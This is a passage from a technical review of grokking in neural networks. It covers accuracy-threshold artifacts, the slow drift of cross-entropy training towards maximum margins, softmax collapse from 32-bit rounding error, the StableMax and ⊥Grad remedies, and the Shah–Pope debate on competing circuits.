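Levi and colleagues turn these losses into accuracies by counting a prediction as right if its squared error is below a chosen threshold. They mostly use a threshold of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. With ρ = 0.9, their formulas imply that training accuracy reaches 95% around step 2,400 and test accuracy around step 23,000. Raising the threshold to 0.1 moves these points to around steps 130 and 2,100, which shortens the delay from about 20,000 steps to about 2,000 without changing the training.

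On this basis, Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". Nothing special happens to the student when its error crosses the threshold. The test loss still takes longer to fall than the training loss, so the lag is real, but the threshold determines how long it looks and how sudden the improvement seems.

### Whether this is the same phenomenon

If grokking means only that test accuracy rises long after training accuracy, the linear model groks. But its test loss falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss, so its decline can slow, but it can never rise. In Gromov's run, the test loss rose to a peak and then fell as the network's features became periodic. Gromov's accuracy measure also has no adjustable threshold, because an answer is right if it has the highest output.

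Kumar and colleagues similarly reserve the term "grokking in loss" for cases in which the training loss falls first and the test loss falls only later. Their polynomial network meets this definition, but Levi and colleagues' linear model does not. They also re-examined a student–teacher task from *Omnigrok* that used nonlinear networks. A single run seemed to grok under some accuracy thresholds but not others, while its training and test losses fell together.

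In both mechanisms, training quickly removes the errors that are easy to reduce and leaves small ones that shrink slowly. These remaining errors matter more on new data than on the training set. The linear model removes them with the features it already has, while Gromov's network needs new features.

A linear model can also show a delay that does not depend on a chosen threshold. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports such a delay in ordinary classification accuracy, without weight decay. The paper uses an exponential loss, which never reaches zero; this is also true of cross-entropy but not of squared error.

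### Models that did not grok without a penalty

The linear model's delay ends only if there are enough examples. When ρ is above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and the student's errors in those directions never shrink. The test loss stalls at a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of its starting value, or a third for ρ = 1.5. Weight decay can lower the test loss further because it acts in every direction.

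Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) encountered this limit in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. They trained a linear model on only two examples to classify numbers as positive or negative. The model received four features of each number x: x itself, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only x was needed, but they set its initial weight close to zero and the other three to 0.9.

With a penalty on the squared weights, the model fitted its training data within about 20 epochs, and its accuracy on new data caught up after one or two thousand. Without the penalty, it did not grok in 1,000,000 epochs.

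This failure is more conclusive than those of the networks whose training stopped after 15,000 or 40,000 steps. Each gradient in a linear model is a combination of the training inputs, so two examples can move the four weights in at most two independent directions. Without weight decay, the weights' components in the other two directions never change. Longer training therefore could not have helped Miller and colleagues' model. Gradient noise could not have helped either, because minibatch gradients are combinations of the same two inputs.

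The result doesn't apply to networks that can learn features. In a linear model, the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged stay fixed throughout training, but in a nonlinear network they shift as the weights change. A step that reduces the training error can therefore also make it possible to improve on new data. Miller and colleagues accept that grokking can occur without a penalty, citing Kumar and colleagues' experiments as examples.

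They also tested Gaussian processes, which predict a new point's label from the training points most similar to it. Training adjusts how quickly similarity fades with distance. One task was again to tell positive from negative numbers. The other was to find the parity of three out of 40 inputs. The remaining 37 were random noise, so the model had to learn to ignore differences in them.

The training objective is a measure of fit minus a complexity term, which measures how far the model's fitted predictions depart from its predictions before it is given the labels. With this term, accuracy on new data rose late in both tasks, although not to 100% on the simpler one. When Miller and colleagues removed the term, neither model grokked.

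This is weaker evidence than the linear result that grokking needs regularisation. The complexity term penalises complicated solutions, but it also ties the fitted predictions to the similarity measure that the model is learning, so removing it changes how the model learns which inputs to ignore. Miller and colleagues warn that the term is an unreliable measure of complexity, since the predictions and the standard for judging them both change during training. They suggest holding one fixed while the other varies to help separate the effects.

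## Cross-entropy training and the slow drift towards large margins

Cross-entropy loss, unlike squared error, keeps falling as the logits grow once a network has every training answer right, so no finite weights minimise it. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights and slowly changes their direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other. In many simple classifiers only the direction affects the answers, because scaling up all the weights doesn't change which score is highest. A slow change of direction could therefore turn a memorising network into a generalising one without weight decay or noise.

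### How fast a linear classifier turns

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the direction ends up for a linear classifier, which answers yes if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no if it is negative. They assume that some choice of weights gets every training example right. Flipping the sign of every "no" input makes the right score positive for all examples. After t steps with a small learning rate, the weights are then

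w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. For almost all datasets, ρ(t) stays bounded. The weight norm therefore grows like log t, and the influence of the starting weights fades.

ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which gives the lowest-scoring training example the highest possible score for a given weight norm. Gradient descent turns towards this direction because each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by about e^(−score), so the lowest-scoring examples eventually dominate. This weighting also explains the slow growth, since a score that rises at a rate of e^(−score) grows like log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the turn towards the maximum margin to linear regression, where gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution.

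An example with two weights shows how slowly they turn towards the maximum-margin direction. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer yes, so that direction is (1, 0). The weights start at (0, 10). With very small steps and an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at high scores, the first weight is log(1 + t) and the second stays at 10, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

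| Time | First weight | Training loss | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.9 | 10⁻³ | 55° |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 36° |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 20° |

Between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the ratio of the second weight to the first only halves, and it doesn't halve again until t = 10¹². Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t.

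This is enough to delay generalization. Suppose the true rule uses only the first input. The model classifies the training example correctly almost from the start, but it gets the new input (1, −1) wrong until the first weight exceeds 10, at about t = 22,000. If the second weight starts at 20 instead of 10, this takes until about t = 485 million. Under squared error with a target of 1, the first weight would stop at 1 and the model would never classify the new input correctly.

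Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, test error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while test loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights increase the loss on each remaining mistake, so test loss can rise while accuracy improves. But nearly all of the improvement came while the network was still fitting its training data. From epoch 2,000, when it made no training errors, to epoch 4,000, test error fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

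### What carries over to deeper networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every output by c^L, for some fixed number L. Many standard networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added at each layer), and L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin of such a network is

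(smallest gap between the right score and the best wrong one) / ‖θ‖^L,

where the smallest gap is over all the training examples.

The theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it approaches the true normalised margin. The loss tends to zero and the weight norm grows as (log t)^(1/L). For a two-layer network, the norm therefore grows by only about 40% between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶, while the logits double.

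Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach, even if they keep moving away and returning, meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (the KKT conditions). A direction can meet these conditions without maximizing the margin, so this does not prove that the network reaches the largest possible margin. The weights also need not settle on a single direction, and Lyu and Li construct a case in which the direction circles forever.

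The theorem also doesn't cover much of what grokking experiments use. It applies to plain gradient descent but not Adam, and the attention and layer normalisation in Power and colleagues' transformers break the scaling rule it assumes.

In practice the margin keeps growing, but slowly. On MNIST, Lyu and Li's network had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

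### Why a large margin means an efficient circuit

Lyu and Li show that maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weight norm that gives every training example a gap of at least 1. Circuit efficiency, the size of a circuit's logits for a given weight norm, measures nearly the same thing. So in the long run, plain gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to favour the kind of circuit that weight decay favours. This gives a mechanism for the implicit effect that Varma and colleagues conjecture acts alongside weight decay.

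However, this implicit effect fades as training goes on. In the two-weight example, weight decay of strength λ would shrink the second weight at a rate of λ. Without weight decay, the second weight shrinks relative to the first at a rate of about 1/(t log t), which is equivalent to a weight decay of 0.00014 at t = 1,000 and only 0.00000007 at t = 1,000,000. The implicit part r in the formula 1/(λ + r) would therefore not be constant, at least in this model.

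A simple model of two competing circuits shows how an efficient circuit can win without a penalty. Let the training score be g² + m²/4, where g is the weight of the generalising circuit and m that of the memorising one. The memorising circuit needs twice the weight for the same score, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation. There a circuit's norm affected only the penalty, but here efficiency also affects the gradient. With exponential loss,

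dg/dt = 2g · e^(−score) and dm/dt = ½m · e^(−score),

so g grows four times as fast as m in percentage terms. If m starts at 1 and g at 0.005, the generalising circuit's score overtakes the memorising circuit's at about t = 2,100.

The delay is very sensitive to the starting weights. If g starts at 0.0025 instead, overtaking happens at about t = 700,000, because the memorising circuit has more time to raise the score, which weakens the gradient for both circuits. With weight decay, the gradient can't keep shrinking in this way because it has to balance the decay, so halving an already small g adds only about (ln 2)/(3λ) to the delay, or 230 when λ = 0.001.

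If g starts at exactly zero, it stays there. The network then only memorises, with a normalised margin of a quarter of the maximum. This memorising direction also meets the first-order conditions in Lyu and Li's theorem, so the theorem can't guarantee that the more efficient circuit will come to dominate.

### A late switch between two solutions

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that training can favour one solution early and another one late. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks with large starting weights, small weight decay and an initial output of zero. If the starting weights are proportional to a large number α, the switch comes at about

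t = (log α)/λ.

Until shortly before this time, training is lazy, and the network acts as the maximum-margin classifier for its starting features. Shortly afterwards, the direction of its weights is close to one that meets the first-order conditions for maximum margin in the whole network, including the features it can learn. Both statements become exact only as α grows without limit and λ shrinks accordingly.

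Weight decay sets the timing. In the lazy phase, it shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt) while their direction barely changes. Large weights let the network fit its data with a tiny change of direction. Once the shrinking has cancelled the factor α, fitting the data requires a substantial change, and the features have to adapt. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the formula gives a switch at about t = 4,600.

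Squaring α only doubles this delay. Truong and colleagues similarly find that, with weight decay, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the squared weight norms before and after generalisation. In the two-weight example without weight decay, the delay grows exponentially with the size of the unhelpful weight.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on a linear classifier with coefficients of the form u² − v², which also appeared in the work on label noise. The classifier had 100,000 inputs and 256 training examples, and the correct label depended on only three inputs. The early solution maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the coefficients, which spreads weight over many inputs, while the late solution maximises the margin relative to the sum of their absolute values, which favours using only a few. With weak weight decay, the classifier fitted its training data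 quickly, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

They then reversed the result by changing the data. When the true rule spread its weight over many inputs and had a large margin in the ordinary sense, the classifier started with perfect test accuracy, then dropped to nearly 50% (chance level). They call this "misgrokking". So a late move towards a larger margin improves generalisation only if that kind of margin suits the task.

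Without weight decay (λ = 0), the predicted switching time is infinite and the two-phase theorem no longer applies. Lyu and colleagues studied this case experimentally instead. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using full batches and cross-entropy. With a weight decay of 0.0001, training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after roughly ten million.

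Without weight decay, the network also generalised eventually, but only between t = 10¹⁰⁰ and t = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, when test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100%. To reach such times, Lyu and colleagues had to raise the learning rate in inverse proportion to the loss. At their original learning rate of 0.002, test accuracy would start to rise only after 5 × 10¹⁰² steps, and rounding error would stop ordinary training long before then.

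This is good evidence that the drift can lead to generalisation on modular addition without weight decay or gradient noise. It is also strong evidence that the drift alone, under plain gradient descent, is far too slow to explain grokking in networks like this one.

### A delay near the edge of separability

The drift can cause a delay of more practical length when the training data nearly allow a network to overfit forever. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies a linear classifier trained without regularisation. Each input has one signal coordinate, which gives the answer exactly, and d coordinates of random noise. To generalise perfectly, the classifier must weight the signal far more heavily than the noise.

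The outcome depends on whether the noise coordinates alone can, by chance, separate the training examples. When the number of examples N is large, they almost certainly can if d/N is above ½ and almost certainly can't if it is below ½. Above ½, the noise weights grow like log t along with the signal weight, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. Below ½, the noise weights settle at a finite size while the signal weight keeps growing, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

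Just below ½, the noise weights settle at a very large size, and the signal weight needs a long time to outgrow them because it grows only like log t. Beck and colleagues calculated the delay in a simplified model with two training points. Close to the threshold, the time the test loss takes to reach a low level, divided by the time the training loss takes, is about

2 · exp(½ · log²(1 − 2d/N)).

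This ratio is roughly 30 when d/N is 0.45 and roughly 80,000 when it is 0.495.

Under plain gradient descent, a marked delay also requires the noise to be strong relative to the signal. The noise weights then reach their large final size before the signal weight has grown much. Even so, test accuracy in these runs began to rise at the start of training. With Adam and d/N at 0.495, weaker noise was enough to produce a marked delay. Test accuracy stayed at chance (50%) for a while before rising, which looks much more like Power and colleagues' curves.

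Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general happens near such critical points. They note that Power and colleagues also saw the longest delays when the training set was barely large enough for generalisation. The resemblance is suggestive, but Beck and colleagues' model has no features to learn, and nobody has shown that a similar threshold applies to the division run.

The case above ½ also shows that a maximum-margin classifier can generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting large margins to help, which is that standard upper bounds on test error are lower for classifiers with larger margins. But in Beck and colleagues' model, using the noise increases the training margin, so gradient descent overfits because of its tendency towards large margins.

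Penalising large logits removes this problem over a range of dataset sizes. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analyse penalties such as label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions. These penalties give each training score a finite ideal value, so training pushes all the scores towards that value instead of raising the lowest ones indefinitely.

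When the signal is exact, the penalty moves the threshold from d/N = ½ to d/N = 1. With 700 noise coordinates, perfect generalisation takes a little over 700 examples instead of about 1,400. The signal coordinate can give every example exactly the same score, but noise weights can generally do so only if there are at least as many of them as examples. Levi and colleagues' linear regression model, which also has to match fixed targets, has its threshold at the same ratio.

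With a weak penalty on the logits and d/N between ½ and 1, the classifier grokked, generalising late and without a steady improvement in test loss. The penalty is explicit regularisation, but it does not act directly on the weights. The delayed improvement came from replacing margin maximisation with a different goal, so a late rise in test accuracy does not by itself show that the margin is responsible.

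### Whether the drift can be fast and sudden

A gradual change in direction can make a single answer flip suddenly, but different answers tend to flip at very different times. In the two-weight example that starts at (0, 10), the model first gets the input (1, −0.5) right at about t = 150, (1, −1) at 22,000 and (1, −1.5) at 3.3 million. Test accuracy would therefore rise over several orders of magnitude in time. It rose even more slowly in Lyu and colleagues' run without weight decay, but in Power and colleagues' division run, most of the rise took place within a tenfold increase in steps.

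That run used Adam, whose rescaling largely makes up for shrinking gradients, so the 1/log t rate does not apply. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent needs about 22 million steps to bring the first weight in the example to 10, while Adam would need only a few tens of thousands. Adam's steps would begin to shrink sharply only when the gradient became comparable to ε, at a weight of around 18.

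But Adam also changes the direction of the drift. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small two-dimensional dataset with gradient descent and with Adam. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, while Adam's solution still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs. So although Adam could make the drift fast enough for the division run, these theorems don't guarantee that it would favour the more efficient circuit.

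## Modular addition halted by rounding error

Some networks may fail to grok without weight decay because of rounding. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied networks that fit their modular addition training data perfectly and then stop improving. They found that once such a network is very confident in its training answers, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to zero and discards most of the training signal. Networks become this confident because, once they fit the data, gradient descent mostly scales up their existing weights.

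### How the training signal disappears

Cross-entropy uses the softmax function to turn the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. The gradient is p − 1 for the right answer's logit and, for each wrong answer's logit, that answer's own probability, so the gradients add up to zero. Before computing the probabilities, programs subtract the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store.

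Barron and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the right one has a logit of 9 and the others have −9. Subtracting the largest logit from each leaves 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are 1 for the right answer and about 0.000000015 for each of the others, which add up to 1.00000003. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to 1. The right answer then has a probability of exactly 1, a loss of zero and a gradient of zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

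Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold for collapse. In a number format with b significant bits, adding anything below 2^(−b) to 1 leaves it at 1. With two possible answers, collapse therefore begins when the gap between their logits exceeds b ln 2. This is 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit, and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. With 113 possible answers and equal logits for all the wrong ones, collapse in 32-bit arithmetic begins at a gap between 16.6 and 21.4, depending on the order in which the computer adds the exponentials.

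The wrong answers' gradients survive because the computer can store very small numbers accurately as long as it doesn't add them to 1. But these gradients have little effect without the right answer's gradient. Normally, the right logit rises by as much as all the wrong ones fall in total. If the logits could move independently, losing the right answer's gradient would make the gap between the right and wrong logits widen 113 times more slowly on this task.

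### Where learning stops

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, using full batches and no weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, test accuracy stayed at chance. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when rounding made the loss on the training examples exactly zero. It rose furthest when they computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, and least in 16-bit. They saw the same pattern with gradient descent when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, so Adam was not the cause.

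This may explain why grokking without weight decay often needs more data. A small training set is easier to memorise, so the network can become confident enough to collapse before it starts to generalise. However, 32-bit rounding may not explain Nanda and colleagues' failed run, since they may have computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

In another test, Prieto and colleagues multiplied the right answer's logit by zero from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalising. Test accuracy stopped improving, which supports their explanation. However, the test is cruder than a real collapse because it also changes the wrong answers' probabilities and gradients.

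Ootani found that tiny rounding differences can flip the outcome of a single run even without a collapse, so one run at each precision would be weak evidence. Prieto and colleagues' case is stronger because generalisation stopped when collapse began.

Some networks start learning again after collapse. Because of the rounding error, the wrong answers' gradients no longer cancel against the right answer's. Liu and colleagues showed that these uncancelled gradients push all the last layer's weight vectors in the same direction, opposite to the network's average features. The average features then move the other way, and the two shifts reinforce each other and grow exponentially. Eventually some examples fall back below the threshold, their gradients suddenly return, and Adam takes an oversized step. This causes a slingshot, which can disrupt the network enough to restart learning.

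### Scaling up existing weights

Once a network has fitted its training data, scaling up all its logits lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In a homogeneous network, growing the weights in the direction they already point scales up the logits, and in many other networks, enlarging the last layer has the same effect.

After the network had fitted its data, the cosine similarity between the training updates and this direction reached 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 would mean pure scaling. At 0.9, scaling dominates, but the part of the update that changes the weights' direction is still about 44% as long as the whole update and provides a useful signal until rounding error interferes.

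Rounding can also stop the slow drift towards large margins. In the earlier classifier that started with weights (0, 10), the first weight grows as log(1 + t). If the program computes the gradient as p − 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero when this weight reaches 16.6, at about t = 17 million. The classifier then stays 31° from the maximum-margin direction. It never classifies the input (1, −2) correctly, whereas with exact arithmetic it would do so at about t = 485 million.

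Growing logits could explain the delay in grokking as well as the stall. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) trained a two-layer network on modular addition with cross-entropy while holding its weight norm fixed. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which restored their original size without changing the norm, removed 83% of the extra delay modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97. The time to fit the training data barely changed. These runs show that logit size affects the delay separately from the norm, but they did not test freely growing weights.

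The delay also depends on how easy the training data are to memorise. Each number modulo 113 normally has its own input to the network. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random string of 14 bits instead, training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation.

### StableMax

To prevent collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

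s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

StableMax then gives answer i a probability of s(zᵢ) / Σ s(zⱼ). Suppose there are 113 answers, with a logit of x for the right one and −x for the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ordinary softmax collapses at about x = 10.7, or slightly earlier if the small terms are rounded away one at a time. StableMax would not fail this way until x reached about 43,000.

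With StableMax and no weight decay, the network grokked on the 40% training set, where it had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. It also grokked on other standard tasks, including sparse parity. The delay remained, with test accuracy rising well after training accuracy. The weight norm increased substantially, and the output layer developed periodic weights like those Nanda and colleagues found with weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising.

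Several other changes supported the diagnosis. Replacing the exponential with 1 + x + x²/2 led to grokking, as did penalising large logits. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only delayed the collapse, because the logits could grow to compensate. Label smoothing prevented the collapse but kept the network from generalising fully.

However, StableMax also enlarges gradients before rounding becomes a problem. With two answers whose logits are 8 and −8, the gap of 16 is just below the 32-bit threshold, so the ordinary softmax still works, but StableMax's gradient is already about 12,000 times larger. Its success could therefore come partly from faster late learning, especially with an optimiser that doesn't fully compensate for small gradients.

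Barron and colleagues provide a cleaner test by fixing the rounding without changing the loss. If m is the logit gap with two answers, the right answer's gradient is

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but only the left side rounds to zero when m is moderately large. Their version computes the right side, which avoided slingshots on a² + b² and let test accuracy keep rising without weight decay. So correcting the arithmetic can help a network generalise without changing the intended loss.

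Maaz reproduced the rounding error in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and found that Barron and colleagues' published code could return invalid gradients for extremely large gaps. Barron and colleagues corrected the published code and explained that the code used in their experiments did not have this flaw.

Prieto and colleagues may have found a similar fix by accident. With a simple reimplementation of PyTorch's log-softmax function, the model kept learning after the loss had reached zero, although it still stopped eventually. It likely kept learning because automatic differentiation also tracked the subtraction of the largest logit, which restores the missing gradient.

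Fixing the softmax is not enough for plain gradient descent, because rounding can also erase updates to the weights. A 32-bit weight near 0.1 stays the same if an update is smaller than about 0.000000004. Prieto and colleagues found that more updates disappeared this way as the gradients shrank. They could not produce grokking with plain gradient descent unless they adjusted the learning rate during training. Adam largely avoids this problem by rescaling the updates.

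### ⊥Grad

Prieto and colleagues' other remedy, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), targets the scaling itself. It removes the part of the gradient g that is parallel to the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ.

For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), then θ · g is −10 and θ · θ is 25. The parallel part is −0.4 times the weights, or (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it from the gradient leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A small gradient descent step using this remainder changes the weights' direction but barely changes their length.

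Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, points out that Prieto and colleagues' implementation also rescales the remainder to the length of the original gradient. In the example, the rescaling multiplies the remainder by about 2.2. Part of any speed-up could therefore come from larger steps, although Adam would cancel much of a constant factor like this.

A one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent with ⊥Grad and no weight decay reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. When Prieto and colleagues used ⊥Grad to train the two-hidden-layer network on modular addition, training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, and sooner than with the best weight decay they tried. The same network had also grokked with StableMax, but with a longer delay between training and test accuracy.

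### A second role for weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same line that scaling enlarges them. Once the two effects balance, the network can lower its total loss only by changing the direction of its weights. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why networks with weight decay generalise late, while those trained with ⊥Grad, which blocks scaling from the start, generalise almost immediately.

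They also argue that weight decay prevents collapse. They tested this by training a network on 200 handwritten digits, with initial weights 100 times their usual size. Without weight decay, every training example eventually collapsed and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weights shrank, some examples recovered their gradients, and test accuracy rose again.

The earlier limits on r, the implicit preference for generalisation, are based on the assumption that training continued normally after the network fitted its data. If rounding error stopped training, we can infer little about r from a failed run without weight decay, and more steps would probably not have helped.

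But weight decay does not reliably prevent collapse with AdamW. Barron and colleagues show that the logits stop growing when the shrinking gradient step balances the decay, at a gap of about ln(1/ε), where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this gap is 18.4, above the 32-bit threshold, so the ordinary softmax can still collapse with a weight decay of 1. With their corrected softmax, they measured gaps of 17.9 at the default ε and 36.8 at an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, close to the predictions.

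Weight decay also seems to help when rounding is not a problem. With the corrected softmax, the network trained on a² + b² reached 85% test accuracy without weight decay and 100% with a decay of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different values of ε, but it suggests that weight decay favors more efficient circuits in addition to preventing numerical stalls.

### Whether the remedies are regularisation

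The corrected softmax only computes the intended loss more accurately, so it is not regularisation. StableMax adds no penalty either, but it changes how much each training example counts. With two answers whose logits are x and −x, its gradient falls roughly as 1/x³. An example with half the logit of another therefore counts about eight times as much, however large both logits become. Under ordinary cross-entropy, this ratio grows without limit as the logits grow, which drives linear classifiers towards the maximum margin. So even if the margin explains why ordinary cross-entropy favours generalisation, that explanation may not apply to StableMax.

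⊥Grad is closer to explicit regularisation because it is designed to block one kind of change to the weights. *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (Mai, 2026) distinguishes it from weight decay, which shrinks the weights. But if the weight norm stays nearly constant, ⊥Grad may favour the more efficient circuit, as training at a fixed norm does.

The two-weight classifier shows how this could speed up generalisation. With very small ⊥Grad steps and no rescaling, the length of its weight vector stays at 10, so the second weight must shrink as the first grows. The classifier then classifies the input (1, −1) correctly at about t = 1,900, compared with t = 22,000 under plain gradient descent. As before, this is an improvement only if the true rule uses the first input.

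Hedges proved that, under standard assumptions, ⊥Grad without rescaling settles at a point where only scaling the weights would lower the loss further. A memorising network could also be at such a point, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network generalises. There is no proof that training settles with rescaling.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that removing the scaling doesn't always improve generalisation. Hedges trained image classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20 seeds. ⊥Grad made them less overconfident, but their average test accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 75.2% with the usual optimiser.

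Mai trained small networks on 500 handwritten digits, 30% of which had wrong labels. ⊥Grad raised the test accuracy of a convolutional network from 52% to 69%, while training accuracy fell from 97% to 71%. Here it acted much like a regulariser, making the wrong labels harder to memorise. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it did not prevent eventual memorisation.

Prieto and colleagues found mixed results on larger tasks too. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 69.3% with the ordinary softmax, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with ⊥Grad. These networks had not stalled the way the arithmetic networks had, so the results do not count against the diagnosis of softmax collapse. But they suggest that the remedies do not usually help networks generalise.

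Preventing the gradient from falling to zero does not guarantee that a network moves towards the general rule. Prieto and colleagues suggest that gradient descent leads to grokking by default unless collapse stops it, but their own results with squared error, which has no softmax, show that this is too strong. Networks with one hidden layer generalised without regularisation, but deeper ones did not. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that, without weight decay, networks that had generalised lost this ability after about ten million steps on the same training data.

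## Whether a slightly more accurate circuit eventually dominates

If a network keeps learning after it has fitted its training data, the training loss alone might favour the generalising circuit. This could happen if that circuit did slightly better than the memorising one on the training examples, and the small differences added up over a long run. It could have an accuracy advantage, meaning it is right on training examples that the memorising circuit gets wrong, or a confidence advantage, meaning it is right on the same examples but gives the correct answers higher scores.

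### Two early proposals

Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, suggested an explanation of grokking in 2021. In his account, a function that memorises every answer perfectly is very complicated, so the network only approximates it and gives the right answers a probability of perhaps 0.95. The true rule is simpler, and training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. The network memorises first and then moves mostly at random. Once it comes close to the true rule, its probabilities for the right answers rise quickly and it stays there.

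The probabilities of 0.95 for the memoriser and 0.99 for the rule are illustrative. They correspond to cross-entropy losses of 0.051 and 0.010, so the rule has about a fifth of the memoriser's loss. With 97 possible answers and equal logits for the wrong ones, the right answer's logit has to lead by 7.51 for a probability of 0.95 and by 9.16 for 0.99, a difference of only 1.65. A memorising network could close this gap by making all its logits 22% larger. Nothing in the loss stops it at 0.95 unless larger logits are penalised, as they are with weight decay.

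Quintin Pope proposed a rival view in 2022, in which training favours circuits that produce right answers on more of the training examples. Pope described a transformer that could memorise two answers using either two separate attention heads (parts that pick out information from the input) or one shared head. Each separate head gets stronger only when its own example comes up, and training on other examples tends to erode it. The shared head gets stronger when either example comes up. Pope thought that merging many circuits in this way would eventually leave one that computes the rule.

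Pope expected a series of partly general circuits between memorising and generalising, while Shah expected none that would help on modular arithmetic. Shah also argued that a memorising circuit with probabilities near 1 would have almost no gradient, so a network that keeps changing can't have reached that point. But Adam can turn very small gradients into steps of nearly full size, which weakens this argument.

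Pope's best evidence was a set of loss curves from a replication of grokking, in which the loss on held-out data began to fall thousands of steps before the training loss did. The first improvement therefore did not seem to come from fitting the training data better. Shah agreed that this was important and that his account had not predicted it. Weight decay could explain it, since shifting weight from one circuit to the other can lower the penalty while the training loss stays the same. Without a penalty, smooth full-batch gradient descent cannot shift weight this way, because every change it makes lowers the training loss, even if only slightly.

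Shah suggested testing his account by raising the learning rate a hundredfold once grokking had begun. If tiny gradients were all that slowed the switch to the true rule, this should speed up the switch a hundredfold. Pope and another researcher also tried smaller increases, with mixed results. On modular division, a fivefold increase worked well from the start of training but destroyed the network's progress when made after grokking had begun. Shah counted this against his account. The test may not be fair, because if these runs used Adam, the optimiser was already compensating for much of the fall in the gradients.

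In a 2023 discussion of Varma and colleagues' work, Shah returned to both proposals. He thought he had been right that memorising produces less confident answers, probably right that there are no useful intermediate circuits, and wrong about the random walk. He agreed with Pope that the generalising circuit develops smoothly, but still judged Pope's view to be wrong overall, partly because it would not easily explain networks that end up with middling test accuracy. He did see a resemblance between Pope's idea of stronger reinforcement and circuit efficiency.

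Shah's conclusion about confidence is based on the circuit efficiency experiments. Because those experiments used weight decay, they don't show whether a more confident circuit would eventually dominate without it.

### Accuracy and confidence in a toy calculation

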